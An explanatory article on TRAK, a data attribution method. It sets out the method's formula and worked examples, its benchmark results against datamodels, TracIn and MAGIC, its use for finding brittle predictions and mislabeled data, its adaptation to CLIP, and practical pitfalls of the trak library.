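# How the TRAK authors used data attribution to understand and debug models

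## What is TRAK, and how does it score training examples?

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, is a data attribution method, which means it scores each example in a machine learning model's training data by its importance to one particular output of the model. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", TRAK gives each training image a score, and the highest scores go to the images that it estimates did most to raise the classifier's confidence in "cat". The photograph is the target example, the input whose output someone wants to explain.

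The scores estimate how the model's output on the target example would have changed if certain examples had been missing from the training data. MadryLab's *TRAK*, the page that hosts the authors' code, describes this as the method's use. Anyone with enough computing power can also measure the change directly by deleting the examples and training the model again. When the deleted examples are the ones with the highest scores, this is called a removal test, and a large change in the output is evidence that the scores identified the right examples. Retraining is a poor way to produce the scores, though, because measuring the effect of each image in a data set of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs, and random variation between runs can easily hide the effect of one image.

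Sung Min Park, Kristian Georgiev, Andrew Ilyas, Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Mądry presented the method in *TRAK* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data* (2024), supervised by Mądry, Park explains that the work has a practical purpose because debugging a model's behavior and selecting good training data both require relating the model's outputs back to the data. In the second half of the thesis, he applies the same ideas to comparing learning algorithms and to "unlearning", which means removing the effect of a small part of the data from a finished model. Mądry also supervised Georgiev's thesis, *Data Attribution*, which covers models ranging from classifiers to generative models.

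### Cheap methods and accurate methods

The ICML tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* connects data attribution to weighted refitting, the classic statistical problem of working out how a fitted model changes when some data points are given more or less weight. Removing an example is the same as setting its weight to zero.

Influence functions are the classical tool for this problem. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss is the measure of error that training drives down. Koh and Liang calculated how the fitted parameters would shift if one training example z counted for slightly more in the loss. Removal is the same calculation with a weight change of −1/n, where n is the number of training examples. It predicts that removing z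 raises the loss on a target example z′ by

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here the gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for how much the other training examples constrain the parameters. Removing z moves the parameters further in directions where those examples vary little.

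The derivation assumes that the parameters sit exactly at the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression on handwritten digits comes close to meeting these assumptions, and Koh and Liang's predictions for the 500 most influential training images closely matched the results of retraining. Deep neural networks break the assumptions, but Koh and Liang argued that the approximations still give useful information about them. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, were less confident, because developers rarely train deep networks close to an exact minimum.

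Their own method, TracIn, does without the Hessian. Training by gradient descent repeatedly takes a few examples and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on them. If a step of size η uses example z, the loss on the target example z′ falls by about η ∇L(z)·∇L(z′). A positive product means that the step reduced the loss on the target, and a negative one that the step increased it. Adding up these amounts over every step would require a replay of the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints, copies of the parameters θₜ that developers save along the way:

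TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(z′; θₜ)

In a test on handwritten digits, the step-by-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change in loss. The checkpoint version is rougher, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. TracIn also measures an example's effect during training, which can differ from the effect of removing it. If the training data contain two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, but TracIn still credits both. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage because the copies together do matter, but it makes TracIn less suited to predicting the result of a removal test.

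Datamodels are accurate but need a lot of computation. *Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas, Park, Logan Engstrom, Leclerc and Mądry, uses regression to predict how removing training examples changes a model's output. The researchers trained thousands of models, each on a different random subset of the training data, and recorded every model's output on the target example. They then fitted a linear predictor with one weight per training example, so that the predicted output for any subset is the sum of the weights of its examples (plus a constant where needed). To test the predictors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they drew new subsets, trained 100 models on each one and averaged the outputs. The predictions and the averages corresponded almost perfectly, which is surprising given how complicated neural network training is. However, few people have the computing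 resources to train a large model thousands of times.

Park and colleagues wanted predictions of this quality from a few trained models. In MIT CSAIL's notice, *Thesis Defense, Sung Min (Sam) Park*, Park described TRAK as a much faster way to estimate datamodels.

### The five steps

TRAK approximates the neural network with a logistic regression, then applies an influence formula to it. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its loss is convex, so classical influence theory works far better on it than on the network.

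The user first has to choose a model output function: the single number, computed from a model and a target example, that the scores should explain. For classifiers the authors chose

f(z; θ) = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the correct label of z. A probability of 0.5 gives 0, a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Unlike p itself, this number has no floor or ceiling, which suits a method that predicts it by adding up scores. It also has a convenient algebraic property. The usual training loss of a classifier, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and this is exactly the loss of a logistic regression whose weighted sum is f. A classifier with many classes thereby becomes a two-way problem of the correct label against all the others.

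Step one is to linearize f. Close to the trained parameters θ̂, a first-order approximation gives

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ̂) + ∇f(z; θ̂) · (θ − θ̂)

The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the gradient ∇f(z; θ̂) can serve as the features for example z in a logistic regression. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is the table of dot products between these gradients, computed after training.

A gradient has one entry per parameter, often millions, and a matrix with millions of rows and columns is too large to invert. In step two TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P and keeps only k numbers:

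φ(z) = Pᵀ ∇f(z; θ̂)

This kind of random projection approximately preserves dot products between vectors if k is large enough, and the influence formula depends on the gradients mainly through their dot products.

The third step estimates what removing each training example would do to the logistic regression. Refitting it n times would be slow, so TRAK starts from the existing fit and takes one step of Newton's method, which replaces the loss surface with a quadratic one and jumps to its minimum. The full formula contains an additional matrix of weights and a denominator specific to each example. As Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, recount, Park and colleagues found that dropping both made little difference to performance. What remains, for a single model, is

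τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

The result τ(z) is a row of n scores, one per training example. The symbols on the right are these:

- φ(z) holds the k projected features of the target example.
- Φ is a table with n rows and k columns, whose row i holds the projected features of training example i.
- (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ is a k-by-k reweighting matrix. It plays the part of the inverse Hessian, and it reduces the weight of directions in which many training examples have large features.
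- Q is an n-by-n diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of training example i. An example with pᵢ close to 1 exerts almost no pull on the parameters, so its score is close to zero.

A positive score means removing the example should lower the output on the target, and a negative score means removing it should raise the output.

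The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so two models trained on the same data give somewhat different outputs and scores. Step four therefore repeats the calculation for M separately trained models and averages the results. The last step, soft thresholding, sets scores near zero to exactly zero and moves the others toward zero by the same small amount. It is based on the assumption that only a small part of the training data has any real effect on a given target example.

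### Scoring three examples and checking the result

Made-up numbers show the arithmetic. Take k = 1, so that each example has a single feature, and three training examples with the features 2, 1 and −1. The target example has the feature 1, and the entries of Q are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Then ΦᵀΦ = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the scores from a single model, before any thresholding, are

- example 1: 1 × (1/6) × 2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.033
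- example 2: 1 × (1/6) × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083
- example 3: 1 × (1/6) × (−1) × 0.3 = −0.05

Example 1 has the largest feature, but example 2 scores higher because the model already gives example 1's correct label a probability of 0.9. Example 3's feature points away from the target's, so its score is negative.

To judge scores like these, Park and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well they predict the effect of training on different subsets of the data. They retrained the model on random subsets of the training data and recorded each retrained model's output on the target example. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the real and predicted outputs, averaged over many target examples. It is 1 if the scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order and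 near 0 if they carry no information about the order.

In the small example there are three subsets of two. Suppose that retraining gave the outputs in the fourth column.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.117 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | −0.017 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 0.033 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The summed scores correctly rank {1, 2} first but swap the other two subsets, so the rank correlation is 0.5. The sums are far from the real outputs in size, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which depends only on order. Measuring only order is sensible for a method that makes several approximations, but a good LDS does not mean that a score can be read as the amount by which the output would change.

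TRAK's formula differs from TracIn's mainly in the reweighting matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. Without the matrix, each training example's score would be the dot product of its gradient and the target's gradient, scaled by Q, which is nearly the same as TracIn at one checkpoint.

With k = 1 the matrix is a single number, 1/6 above, and cannot affect the ranking, but with two features it can. Suppose that ΦᵀΦ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because most training examples share the first feature and only one has the second. For a target with features (3, 1), a training example with features (3, 0) has a dot product of 9, and one with features (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Reweighting by the inverse of ΦᵀΦ changes these values to 0.09 and 1, which reverses the order. The widely shared feature gets less weight because many other examples would still supply it after one was removed. Koh and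 Liang tested a similar omission by dropping the inverse Hessian from their formula for a model that distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 7. Every training image with the target's label then appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, although many of the images that were actually harmful had the target's label.

### Where the approximations hold

Park and colleagues name two limits. The model must be differentiable because every step uses gradients, which excludes models such as ordinary decision trees. The linear approximation in step one must also hold, and because it describes the network near its trained parameters, it should become less reliable as removals become large enough for retraining to produce very different parameters.

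Tong and colleagues, statisticians at Columbia University, later worked out how much error each approximation adds. They compared two extreme cases, a training example identical to the target and one statistically independent of it. The Newton step added little error, but linearization can add an error as large as the influence being estimated. The identical example still scores far higher than the independent one, so the scores continue to separate strong influence from weak.

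Projection can close the gap between the scores of identical and independent examples. Projecting d parameters to k dimensions reduces the identical example's score to about k/d of its original value, but an independent example's score only to about √(k/d). In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the identical group's scores by the 95th percentile of the independent group's scores. A ratio above 1 means that the groups are well separated. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearization. It fell to 1.42 after projection to 150 dimensions, 0.89 at 50 dimensions, and 0.42 at 20.

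This means TRAK is better at finding the most influential examples than at ranking them exactly, and if k is too small, it can miss even those examples. The main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas large neural networks usually have more. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, but how small k can safely be for a large network still has to be tested.

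## What does TRAK reveal about image classifiers, and can it find mislabeled data?

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For quick experiments they used CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They also tested it on one text task, QNLI, in which the language model BERT predicts whether a sentence answers a question.

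### How well the scores predict retraining

The main test measured the LDS, the rank correlation between real and predicted outputs. For each data set, the researchers drew 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training examples, and trained five models on each subset. They averaged the five models' outputs to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs. They then calculated the correlation for each of 2,000 target examples and took the mean.

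The table shows the LDS of three methods, with the number of trained models that each one used to compute its scores.

| Data set and model | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20 models) | 0.199 (5,000 models) | 0.056 (20 models) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100 models) | 0.1445 (30,000 models) | 0.008 (1 model) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (10 models) | 0.344 (20,000 models) | 0.077 (1 model) |

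TRAK did better than datamodels while using at least 250 times fewer models. On ImageNet, its scores took about two days to compute on one GPU, while the datamodels would have taken about a year. The comparison holds only for these budgets, because datamodels can overtake TRAK with more training runs. TRAK also improves with more models, and reached 0.413 on CIFAR-10 with 100.

These correlations are still modest. If the real and predicted outputs are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.271 means that TRAK puts two random subsets in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An LDS of 0.413 raises this to about 64%. The test is hard, though. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 differ in about 25,000 images, but most of those images barely affect any given target, so the real outputs may differ only slightly, and averaging five models does not remove all the random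 variation.

TRAK's scores also differ considerably from datamodel scores. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of only 0.26 when TRAK used 100 models, and 0.19 when it used 20. They calculated this for 1,000 targets, counting only training images with a nonzero datamodel weight. TracIn's correlation with the datamodel scores was 0.00, so TRAK recovers something that TracIn misses. But two methods that both predict the results of retraining can disagree about individual images, which is consistent with the finding of Tong and colleagues that TRAK's exact ranking is unreliable.

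TRAK becomes less accurate when parts of the method are removed. On CIFAR-2, the full formula had an LDS of 0.499. The LDS fell to 0.056 without the reweighting matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and to 0.391 without the confidence weights in Q. On CIFAR-10, replacing gradients from the whole network with features from the layer before the output lowered the LDS from 0.413 to 0.120.

Users can train fewer models, however, by taking several checkpoints from each training run. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, close to the 0.355 from 100 separate runs.

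### Newer methods score much higher on small removals

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) has since surpassed TRAK's 2023 results. It calculates influence exactly instead of approximating it from the finished model. The method gives each training example a weight in the loss, then works backward through every training step to find how the final output responds to a small change in each example's weight. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, it adds up their responses and reverses the sign.

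They also changed what the scores have to predict by fixing the starting parameters and data order, so that only the choice of training examples varied. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Their baselines were TRAK and EK-FAC, another approximation of influence functions.

The 0.96 isn't directly comparable to TRAK's 0.271, because Park and colleagues removed half of the data and averaged over random training runs. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, since it extrapolates from the effect of very small changes in the weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds and found that MAGIC's average LDS was 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed.

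MAGIC also needs a lot of compute when there are many targets. Each target needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The 2,000 targets in the TRAK evaluation would therefore take as much compute as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs. TRAK needs nearly the same compute however many targets there are, although Ilyas and Engstrom found it slower than MAGIC for a single target.

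Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs by measuring weighted mixtures of targets in each pass. For 500 CIFAR-10 targets, their SPELL method had an LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, again with 1% of the data removed. They did not include TRAK in the comparison, so it's unclear whether SPELL or TRAK is better with that amount of computation.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights must not change the result erratically. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the method reached an LDS of 0.96 on an 86-million-parameter model learning arithmetic, but only with a suitable value for one small constant in the optimizer. Setting the constant to zero produced non-finite scores, and setting it to 10⁻⁴ stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

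### What the highest- and lowest-scoring examples look like

Park and colleagues showed the training examples with the most positive and most negative scores for randomly chosen targets. Both kinds resembled the target, but the most helpful images nearly always belonged to the target's class, and the most detracting nearly always to another class. For a photograph of a cat, for example, a detracting image might be a dog with similar fur in a similar pose.

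The text examples follow the same pattern. In one QNLI target, the question is which genre of music the band Lindisfarne belongs to, and the sentence describes them as folk-rock. The highest-scoring training example has a question about which genre of music a nightclub features, and is labeled "yes" because its sentence contains the answer. The lowest-scoring example has a question about which genre Madonna started out in, and is labeled "no".

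The researchers did not treat these examples as strong evidence, though they are easy to understand. They call visual inspection subjective and unreliable, because two images can look alike without one having much influence on how a model classifies the other. A simple search for similar images would also return plausible matches. The researchers tested a method that scores training images by how similarly the network represents them. Such methods often produce convincing examples, but this one could not usefully predict the results of retraining.

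### Finding predictions that depend on a few images

A classifier's correct prediction can depend on just a few training images. Ilyas, Park and their co-authors called such predictions brittle in their work on datamodels. For each target image, they looked for a small set of training images whose removal would make a retrained model misclassify the target. Attribution scores guide the search, since removing the highest-scoring images should lower the model's output fastest.

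Retraining without the set then shows whether removing it is enough to change the prediction. If removing 30 images changes the prediction, the smallest set that would do so has at most 30 images. A failed search is less conclusive, because a search with better scores might have found a set that worked.

Park and colleagues repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 with TRAK scores in place of datamodel scores. TRAK scores from 100 models were about as good at finding brittle predictions as datamodel scores from 50,000 models, even though the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.26. TRAK can do this without ranking the whole training set correctly, because the task only requires enough of the most influential images to appear near the top, where TRAK is most reliable.

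For debugging, this result is more useful than the LDS. To learn why a classifier gave a certain answer, someone can start with a short list of images and check by retraining whether the answer depended on them. If it did, those images are the first place to look for duplicates, misleading backgrounds or wrong labels.

### Comparing two ways of training a classifier

Attribution scores can also show how a change in the training procedure affects what a model learns. Harshay Shah, Park, Ilyas and Mądry developed a method called ModelDiff for this in 2022. It treats the scores for a target as a list of numbers, one per training image, always in the same order. The lists from two training procedures can therefore be compared directly, even if the networks have different internal structures.

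ModelDiff first computes these lists for both procedures. It then finds groups of images on which the two kinds of model behave differently, and the researchers work out which feature the images in each group share. Finally, they change that feature in test images and check whether the change affects the two kinds of model differently.

One of the original case studies concerned data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training. The researchers trained classifiers with and without augmentation on Living17, a set of 17 animal classes from ImageNet. The classifiers trained with augmentation used spider webs as a cue for the class "spider", so they could mistake another object in a web for a spider.

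Park and colleagues ran the same case study with TRAK scores from 100 models and reproduced the spider-web finding with about a hundredth of the computation. This is good evidence that TRAK can replace datamodels in the first step of ModelDiff, but weaker evidence that it helps people find unknown problems, because the researchers already knew the answer and tested only one case.

### Why a wrong label might stand out

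TRAK could help find mislabeled data. One way is to look for training examples with strongly negative scores on correctly labeled targets.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat. If the photograph is labeled "cat", its entry in Q is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is mislabeled "dog", the recorded label has a probability of 0.1, so the entry is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With two classes, changing the label also reverses the sign of the example's features, because evidence for "cat" is evidence against "dog". The mislabeled photograph's score on similar cat targets is therefore negative instead of positive, and nine times as large in magnitude.

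A negative score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because a correctly labeled dog that looks like a cat can also reduce the classifier's confidence on cats. The images with the most negative scores usually come from a different class than the target. Adding up an example's scores over many targets should help, since a difficult but correctly labeled dog ought to raise the classifier's confidence on other dogs. This requires targets with reliable labels.

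The Madonna example from QNLI may be mislabeled. Its sentence describes her as starting her career as a disco diva, which seems to answer the question about her first genre, but the label is "no". TRAK ranked it as the most detracting example for a similar question whose label was correct. Park and colleagues do not discuss the label, and one example is little evidence of how often such a search would find mislabeled data.

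The other approach is to use each training example as its own target. This gives a self-influence score, which for a single TRAK model is

τ(zᵢ)ᵢ = φ(zᵢ)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

The first factor in the score is large when few other training examples share the example's features. The second is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. A mislabeled example should have a high score because the other training data support a different label, so removing the example would make the model much less likely to predict the recorded one. Rare but correctly labeled images can also have high scores, so a person still has to check the list.

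Researchers had used self-influence in this way before TRAK. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) describes a procedure that goes back to Koh and Liang. The experimenters give a random 10% of the training examples the most likely wrong label according to the model, then train on the altered data and rank the examples by self-influence. They measure how many of the wrong labels a person would find by checking only the top of the list. In tests on small sets of digits and photographs, the share found varied widely among 50 versions of the same model, which is a reason to average over several models, as TRAK does.

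Another difficulty is that a large network can memorize a wrong label so well that pᵢ approaches 1, which shrinks the self-influence score toward zero. On two data sets with 20% wrong labels, TracIn beat a competing method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, but lost on a simpler set of clothing images. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) suggests that the network may already have memorized some of the wrong clothing labels by the twentieth pass through the data, when the measurement began.

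TRAK is partly protected against this because the original version trains each model on a random subset of the data and averages the entries of Q over all the models. Some of the models have never seen a given wrong label, so they cannot have memorized it.

### Tests on wrong labels

Park and colleagues did not test whether TRAK can find mislabeled data. They cite earlier work that used data attribution to find mislabeled examples and clean data sets, and they expect TRAK to improve many such applications. They did not use this task to judge attribution methods. They accept that it can be a useful proxy, but argue that the results may depend too much on the details of the task to allow comparisons between different settings.

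Two later benchmarks illustrate their concern, because they reached opposite results on CIFAR-10. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) changed some training labels and ranked the examples by self-influence. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On handwritten digits, most methods beat guessing and some came close to 1. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, every method did much worse, and only TRAK stayed above 0.5.

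In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also changed labels at random, but they looked for the wrong ones among the lowest-scoring examples. They plotted the share of wrong labels found as a person checks more of the list, and measured the area under the curve. Guessing gives about 0.5 here too, and a perfect ranking gives slightly less than 1. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 10 models scored 0.501, no better than guessing, while TracIn scored 0.700 and two versions of influence functions scored 0.656 and 0.630. TRAK was also close to 0.5 on handwritten digits (0.495), a table of credit data (0.504) and QNLI (0.500).

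Ley and colleagues suggest that their 10 models may have been too few. They did not try more because TRAK was already the slowest method in their comparison, taking 1,814 seconds on CIFAR-10 against 558 for TracIn. Deng and colleagues used up to 50 models, but they also ranked the examples differently, so the two benchmarks do not show which difference mattered. Running both rankings with the same models and the same wrong labels would help settle this.

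Neither benchmark included the simplest alternative, ranking examples by 1 − pᵢ alone. This needs only the model's probability for each recorded label, with no gradients or projection. In the two-class formula, 1 − pᵢ is also the only part of the self-influence score that a wrong label changes for a given trained model, because a wrong label reverses the sign of φ(zᵢ), which leaves the other part the same. TRAK's self-influence scores would have to beat this ranking to justify the extra computation.

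Both benchmarks also used artificial mistakes. A random change might label a truck as a frog, which is easy for a person to notice and contradicts most other training data. Human annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes or disagree about unclear images, and those errors are harder to distinguish from unusual images with correct labels. A good result on random changes would therefore probably overstate how well TRAK finds mistakes in a real data set.

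## How was TRAK adapted to CLIP, and how can others run it?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and another that does the same for captions. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's embedding is similar to its own caption's embedding and different from those of other captions.

Park and colleagues wanted to find the training pairs that taught a CLIP model to associate a given image with a given caption, so the target example is an image-caption pair. They could not directly reuse their output function for classifiers, because it uses the probability of the correct label and CLIP has no fixed set of labels.

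### Matching images and captions as two classification problems

CLIP trains on batches of n pairs. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity of image i and caption j, calculated as the dot product of their embeddings. For image i, the n captions in the batch act as classes, and the probability that the model gives to the correct one is

p₁ = exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ)

For caption i, the n images act as classes, and the correct image has the probability

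p₂ = exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ)

The training loss for the pair is −log p₁ − log p₂, the sum of two ordinary classification losses. (CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a learned constant, which these formulas leave out.) Since each half is a classification problem, each has log-odds of the kind that TRAK already uses for classifiers. Park and colleagues add the two:

f = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) + log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

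The first term equals Sᵢᵢ minus the log of the sum of exp(Sᵢⱼ) over all the wrong captions, so it measures how much higher the right caption scores than the wrong ones. The second term does the same for images.

For example, suppose an image has a similarity of 4 with its own caption, and similarities of 2 and 1 with two other captions. Then p₁ is 0.84 and its log-odds are 1.69. If the caption's similarities with the two other images are 3 and 0, p₂ is 0.72 and its log-odds are 0.95. The model output for the pair is 1.69 + 0.95 = 2.64.

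Adding the log-odds introduces an approximation that the classifier version does not need. A classifier's loss depends only on f, but CLIP's loss also depends on how f is split between the two directions. Log-odds of 1 and 1 give a loss of 0.63, while log-odds of 2 and 0 have the same sum but give 0.82. For the confidence weight in Q, the TRAK code uses 1 minus the average of p₁ and p₂, which is 0.22 in the earlier example. This weight is exact if both log-odds change by the same amount, and approximate otherwise.

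### Removing the pairs that TRAK ranks highest

Park and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and chose 100 image-caption pairs as targets. For each target, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch ten times to average out random variation. They then measured how similar the target's image and caption embeddings still were.

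They compared TRAK with two other ways of choosing the 400 pairs. One was TracIn, and the other was to take the target's nearest neighbors, the training pairs whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to the target's.

| Pairs removed | Average fall in normalized similarity |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbors in CLIP space | 0.11 |
| Highest TracIn scores | No significant effect |

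The TracIn result is a useful control because it shows that removing 400 pairs does little damage by itself. The nearest-neighbor result is more informative because those pairs look like good explanations of the target, and many people would pick them by eye, but removing them had less than a third of the effect of removing the pairs TRAK selected.

The authors' blog post, *TRAK-ing Model Behavior with Data*, describes the retrained models as "36% less aligned" on the targets. This is a loose reading of the paper, which reports a fall of 0.36 in a normalized similarity. Even an unrelated image and caption can have a cosine similarity above zero, so the percentage fall in the original cosine similarity need not be the same. The post also reports a 4% drop for TracIn, which the paper does not treat as significant.

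According to the post, removing only the top 50 pairs produced a 16% drop, almost half the effect of removing 400, so the influence is concentrated near the top of TRAK's ranking.

TRAK's choices can differ from those of a search for similar images. For one target, a photograph of giraffes captioned "a couple of animals", the nearest neighbors are pictures of giraffes, but the caption's wording mattered more in TRAK's ranking than the giraffes did. This makes sense for a model that has to pick the right caption from a batch, since the phrase is a vague description of giraffes and the model has to learn it from other captions that use it. For someone debugging a CLIP model, this suggests looking at how annotators wrote the captions as well as at what the photographs show. This is only one example, though, and the removal test establishes only that the selected pairs mattered as a group. Rewriting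 the captions and retraining would test whether their wording was the reason.

The experiment is strong evidence that TRAK finds pairs that matter to a CLIP model of this size, but weaker evidence about models trained on web data. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs, and any 400 of them may have so many substitutes that removing them changes little. Park and colleagues studied only this one question about CLIP. In the blog post, they suggest looking for a much smaller part of LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, that would produce similar embeddings, but they did not try it.

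### Running TRAK with the trak library

The authors' library, trak, computes the scores for any suitable model written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Its central object is called TRAKer. The user gives it a model, the name of a task and the number of training examples, then goes through the following steps:

1. **Load a checkpoint.** The user calls `load_checkpoint` with a set of trained parameters and an ID number.
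2. **Featurize the training data.** `featurize` computes the gradient of the output function for each training example, projects it to k numbers and stores them together with the example's entry in Q. The user repeats the first two steps for every checkpoint.
3. **Finalize the features.** `finalize_features` computes Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ for each checkpoint. This is the part of the TRAK formula that depends on the training data but not on the target.
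4. **Score the targets.** `start_scoring_checkpoint` and `score` compute the projected gradients of the target examples, again for every checkpoint.
5. **Finalize the scores.** `finalize_scores` combines the results into one score for each pair of training example and target.

The library saves the features to disk, so a user who later wants to examine another prediction only has to repeat the last two steps. Different machines can also process different checkpoints at the same time.

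A mistake in the second step can ruin the scores without raising an error. According to TRAK's *API reference*, `featurize` can store examples in the order they arrive. If the data loader shuffles the training set, as loaders normally do during training, the scores will be attached to the wrong examples. The user has to turn shuffling off or pass each example's position.

The default projection dimension, k, is 2,048. ΦᵀΦ cannot be inverted when there are fewer training examples than dimensions, so a user with a small data set has to lower k or add a regularization term, which the library sets to zero by default. Users can also save time by using gradients from only some of the network's parameters, but the earlier CIFAR-10 results suggest that using only the end of the network is a poor choice.

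The library does not run removal tests, so users who want to check whether the top examples mattered have to delete them and retrain the model with their own training code.

### Defining an output function for a new task

The library comes with output functions for image classification, text classification and CLIP. For any other task, including text generation, users have to write their own. According to TRAK's tutorial on custom tasks, this requires two functions. `get_output` returns the number f that the scores should explain, and `get_out_to_loss_grad` returns how strongly the training loss responds to a change in f, which supplies the entries of Q. For a classifier, this is 1 − p. If the user cannot work out a formula, PyTorch can compute the derivative automatically.

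In CLIP, the output for an image-caption pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, and recomputing a whole batch's embeddings for every gradient would be slow. The TRAK library instead computes the embeddings of up to 50,000 pairs once at the start, then compares each image and caption with a random sample of 300 of them. The source code is more likely to draw pairs that come later in the stored list, which is harmless if the list is in random order but could bias the comparison if it is sorted.

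The loss formula printed in TRAK's CLIP tutorial has the wrong signs, so minimizing it would push matching images and captions apart. The code for the output function has the signs right. The weights in Q can cause a more serious problem, because the code calculates p₁ and p₂ only from the pairs that the user passes in together. If the user passes in one pair at a time, as the tutorial's sample loop appears to do, there are no other pairs to compare it with. Both probabilities are then exactly 1, so the weight and every score are 0. Passing in larger batches avoids this.

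### Projecting gradients without storing the matrix

The random projection is the hardest step to run on a large model. For a network with 300 million weights, reducing each gradient to 1,024 numbers requires a random matrix with about 307 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would take up 1.2 terabytes, far more than a GPU's memory.

Park and colleagues wrote GPU code, called fast_jl, that never stores the projection matrix. Each entry is randomly +1 or −1, and a random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. The GPU can therefore generate entries when it needs them and then discard them. The seed must stay fixed because the dot products between training and target gradients are only meaningful if both go through the same projection.

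The projected features are small enough to store. With 100,000 training examples, k = 1,024 and two bytes per number, they take up about 0.2 gigabytes per checkpoint, compared with 60 terabytes for the unprojected gradients.

### What a run costs

With M separately trained models, the cost of TRAK is roughly

M × (time to train one model + time to compute and project the gradients)

Park and colleagues report that attribution for BERT on QNLI takes about two hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, or 16 GPU-hours. The blog post gives a similar figure of 17 hours on one A100, and compares it with 125 GPU-days, about 176 times as much GPU time, for less accurate datamodels.

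Training is often the larger part of the computation, and the authors tested two ways to reduce it on CIFAR-10. One is to stop training early and compute the scores from unfinished models, but the LDS falls as training gets shorter. The other is to take several checkpoints from each run, which lost little accuracy in the comparison described earlier. This saves only training time, because the gradients still have to be computed at every checkpoint. If each training run takes 30 minutes and the gradients take 10 minutes per checkpoint, 20 separate models need 800 minutes, while 20 checkpoints from two runs need 260.

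Reusing runs is probably better for someone who already has checkpoints saved while training a model, since they may not need to train anything new. Both experiments used a small image classifier, though, so the best choice of checkpoints could be different for a model like CLIP.

### The state of the library and its alternatives

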